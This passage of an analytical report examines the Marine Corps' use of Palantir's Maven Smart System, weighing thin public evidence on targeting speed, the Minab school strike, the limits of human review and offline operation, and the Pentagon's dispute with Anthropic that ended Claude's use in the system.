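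Virginia Burger, a former Marine officer at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that MSS was now about as permanent as a Pentagon program can be. She urged scrutiny of Palantir's personal ties to the Trump administration. An anonymous former senior defense official said making MSS the main platform for all command and control could "lock them in for a decade". The official supported Feinberg's proposals overall and thought their success would depend on execution.

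The Corps already depends on MSS to some extent, since it files its situation reports through the system and encourages units to build tools there. To switch suppliers, it would have to rebuild those tools, retrain their users and keep reports moving in the meantime. Government ownership of the data and interfaces would let the Corps move its records to another system, but the applications that use those records might not run there. The 2027 request also includes money for other companies to develop applications on MSS. This would give the military more applications to choose from, but also more to replace if it leaves Palantir's platform.

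## What benefits and risks does the evidence show?

Officials say that MSS speeds up decisions, shows everyone the same information and replaces several separate systems. Most of the public evidence for these claims comes from people who bought, sell or run the system, and little of it is about Marines.

The claim that MSS reduces the number of separate systems staff need is the easiest to accept. According to CSIS, Stanley said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between "eight or nine systems" and could now go from finding a target to acting on it in one. But using fewer systems does not guarantee better decisions, and MSS has not replaced every system. In a March 2026 exercise with the Army, Marines still used a separate set of Army command software.

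### What Marines have reported

I MEF used MSS in Balikatan 25, the 2025 edition of a yearly exercise with the Philippines, and while recertifying as a joint task force headquarters. The Marine Corps mentions both events in one sentence of its press release on the purchase, but does not describe what the staff did with the software or give any measurements.

The Corps was announcing its own purchase, so it was not impartial. The two events show that a large Marine headquarters could run MSS in demanding exercises, but not that the staff planned faster or made fewer mistakes.

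The only Marine performance figure that appears to be public comes from Ivy Sting 5, an Army exercise at Fort Carson. Before a rocket launcher fires, someone has to clear the airspace by making sure that no friendly aircraft will cross the rocket's path. Marines sent the expected flight paths of rockets from HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher, directly to Marine, Navy and Army systems. They told Marine Corps writers covering the exercise that this cut clearance time by "up to 80%".

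Such a cut would shorten a ten-minute check to two minutes. But the Corps did not report the actual times or the number of attempts, and "up to" describes the best case. It credited the improvement to a shared data network and AI workflows. MSS supplied the common picture, but the Army's software and a new communications network also contributed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from MSS. The long-range fires were also simulated, although other parts of the exercise used live ammunition.

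Marines may still have saved time, because a flight path that arrives as data doesn't have to be read out over a radio and retyped. This also removes a chance to copy it wrongly. The Corps reported that passing targets from machine to machine had "dramatically increased" accuracy as well as speed, but it gave no figure for accuracy.

The field evaluation in all three MEFs could have provided better evidence, but the Corps does not appear to have published its results.

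### Twenty people against two thousand

The most striking public evidence of MSS's productivity gains, according to CSIS, comes from the Army. CSIS quotes Probasco, who wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The Army cell had about 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

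Probasco does not define "performance" in that passage, and she cites no document for the comparison. The word could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of targets that were correct. Her team interviewed people between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They wanted to learn how the Army had managed to build MSS, and she states that the details of the system and its use were not their focus. CSIS later presented the comparison as "an assessment of the system's impact", which makes it sound more like a test than it was.

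The two headcounts may also cover different jobs. The 18th Airborne Corps' 20 people worked in the cell itself, while the 2,000 counted for the Iraq cell may include staff elsewhere who gathered and analyzed intelligence for it. If so, a fair count for the corps would include the people who supplied its data, and perhaps the company engineers who worked beside its soldiers. The Iraq cell was also fighting a war, while the corps' cell was practicing and had the benefit of two decades of other improvements in sensors and communications.

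The comparison is evidence that a small staff with MSS can do work that used to take many more people, but not that productivity rose a hundredfold.

Better data may exist, because the Army's program hired a company called MORSE to test the software continuously during development, but the results do not appear to be public. The Pentagon's inspector general examined Project Maven in 2022, and Probasco reports that the findings were favorable. That review covered how well the team managed its contracts and did not establish how often the algorithms were right. Its main recommendation was to document the process.

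### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Terrill reports that officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

These figures suggest that the pace fell sharply after the first day, from about 1,000 targets to an average of roughly 330 a day. That would be normal, because planners usually prepare the targets for an opening attack well in advance. The first day is therefore a poor guide to how quickly MSS helps people find new targets. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available.

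Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, makes a much larger claim. He told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. CSIS, citing Manson's book, reports an anonymous NGA official's estimate that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models add a further fivefold increase. These people were describing different things, and none of them has published a method for checking the numbers.

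Even an accurate count of buildings struck would leave out most of what matters. If a command strikes 1,000 buildings in a day and 50 turn out to be empty or belong to civilians, the count is still 1,000. It also does not show how many civilians died in the other 950, or whether the strikes weakened the enemy. Finding that out requires investigating the strikes afterward.

### The school in Minab

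On the first day of the war, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to The Intercept (2026). Two US officials told the outlet that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. One said that the military had mistaken the school for part of a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Central Command had used long-outdated coordinates from another defense agency. The school building had once belonged to the base, according to New York Times reporting cited by Human Rights Watch (2026).

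Human Rights Watch argued that the findings showed a violation of the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because the military must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. Legal scholars were still examining the question in November, including in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026).

MSS's role is less clear. In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Bloomberg published its own investigation in September. A Russian-language summary, *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), lists outdated data, satellite images and the Maven system among the things the Pentagon had used. This connects Maven to the process that led to the strike, but does not establish that an algorithm chose the school or mislabeled it.

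Old data is the best-supported cause, and it could also have misled a staff using paper maps. But MSS may still have contributed, because its main selling point is that it brings current information together. An outdated entry on a shared map can look as reliable as a fresh one, and more people will act on it. No public account appears to answer the important question of whether MSS held newer information showing a school at that location and, if so, why nobody noticed it.

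Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The additional AI could help if it compares old target records with recent images and flags records that no longer match, but the command would still need people with enough time to investigate each warning.

### How much can human review catch?

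The usual reply to fears about AI targeting is that people still check the labels and order the strikes. Sankar told CBS that AI picking the targets is "not what's happening". CSIS says MSS can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigor, but gives no measurements of rigor.

Human review is a safeguard, and soldiers used it properly when they switched off failing algorithms. How much it catches depends on how much time reviewers have. If Sankar's single planner looked at all 1,000 strikes in four hours, each would get about 14 seconds. That figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on targets in Iran, because planning may only mean matching weapons to targets that others have already checked. But Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If a cell of 20 divided these evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. An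 analyst could spot a badly labeled fishing boat in that time, but would struggle to find out what a building is now used for.

The vision models have needed this checking. In tests from 2024 or earlier, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. The models had been trained mostly on desert images and did worse elsewhere, which is a concern for the Marine Corps because it expects to fight on islands and at sea. They have probably improved since, but there appear to be no newer public figures, and none at all for ships.

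There is also little evidence that better identification protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, a study published by the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI had reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm rose when the technology arrived, but AI may not have caused the increase, since the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017. The study covers Maven's early tools rather than the Marines' use of MSS, and no public report appears to link a Marine unit's use of MSS to a mistaken strike.

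### Working without a connection

A Marine unit close to an enemy can expect jamming, which could cut its link to MSS. If the unit loses the link at noon, when the map shows an enemy boat just offshore, any saved copy of the map will still show the boat there at three o'clock. By then, a boat traveling at 20 knots could be 60 nautical miles away.

Project Dynamis is working on this at Fort Carson and in Charleston, South Carolina. The Charleston team set up a command post at a Navy experiment that tested more than 40 communications technologies. The officer who planned the team's part said it taught them how to organize the flow of information when a unit has to run its systems on site instead of in a distant cloud.

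The Corps reported that the network at Fort Carson could repair itself and that connectivity was "never a single point of failure". It did not report how much jamming the network faced, how long any unit worked offline, or which MSS functions still worked offline. The exercise shows that the Corps takes the risk of losing connectivity seriously, but it does not show that the Corps has solved the problem.

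DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps’ inaugural agentic and genAI workshop spotlighted need for training* (2026) reports that Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said in April 2026 that AI at the front can keep decisions local when connections fail. But the equipment has to be small and light enough to move, needs power and cooling, and gives off heat that an enemy might detect. It also often runs smaller, less capable models. A unit trying to stay hidden may therefore have weaker AI when it can't ask a larger headquarters for help.

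Clark also said that Marines who don't trust the technology won't use it. After the Corps' first workshop on generative AI, he said training was one of the participants' main requests. At the front, that training would have to include how to recognize when a map is out of date and how to work without a map.

### The missing plan for CJADC2

The Government Accountability Office published its finding about CJADC2 four months before the Marines bought MSS. The finding covers the Pentagon's whole effort to connect the services, so it is not an assessment of MSS itself. According to CSIS, besides the missing framework and goals, the GAO found that the military departments were duplicating work, that restrictive rules limited data sharing, and that people had limited knowledge of what others had learned from experiments.

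The Marine purchase reduces duplication a little, because the Corps adopted a system that others already used instead of building its own. Putting one office, the CDAO, in charge of MSS could also help. The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. But buying the same software does not settle what the services should achieve with it. For example, unless someone decides how quickly target data should get from an Army sensor to a Marine launcher, nobody can say whether the time saved at Fort Carson was enough.

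### The dispute over Claude

The language model in MSS was Anthropic's Claude until 2026. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. It signed its own $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered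 staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

On March 20, Colonel Smith of Project Dynamis told Janes that Marines would not use Claude in MSS, citing the Pentagon's guidance (Rozouvan and Barton). He did not say that Marines had tested Claude and found it lacking.

The Pentagon used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic went to court twice. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

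By then MSS had changed models. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said on September 10 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved away from Claude "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Across the Pentagon's classified systems, the move was about 90 percent complete. The 180-day deadline had passed on September 2, so the department as a whole seems to have missed it.

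Palantir says that its software works with many models and that customers can exchange them. The move away from Claude supports this, but the switch was not simple. Michael said earlier in 2026 that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily start using others, because every model needs a lot of work before it can run on a classified network. Once several models have been prepared this way, switching between them should be much easier.

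Sankar said in October that the replacement had not affected operations. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than both. Both men had reasons to present the change as a success, and neither gave test results. Users can like a model that makes more mistakes, especially if it answers quickly. A unit that had built a tool around Claude would need to run the same documents through the new model and compare the answers before relying on it.

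Marines can probably choose between ChatGPT and Grok at present, the two models that Michael said Maven users had tried. Sankar also listed models from Google and Nvidia, but he was describing the Pentagon as a whole. The Corps does not appear to have published a list of models for its own version of MSS, and the options may differ between the unclassified, secret and top secret networks.
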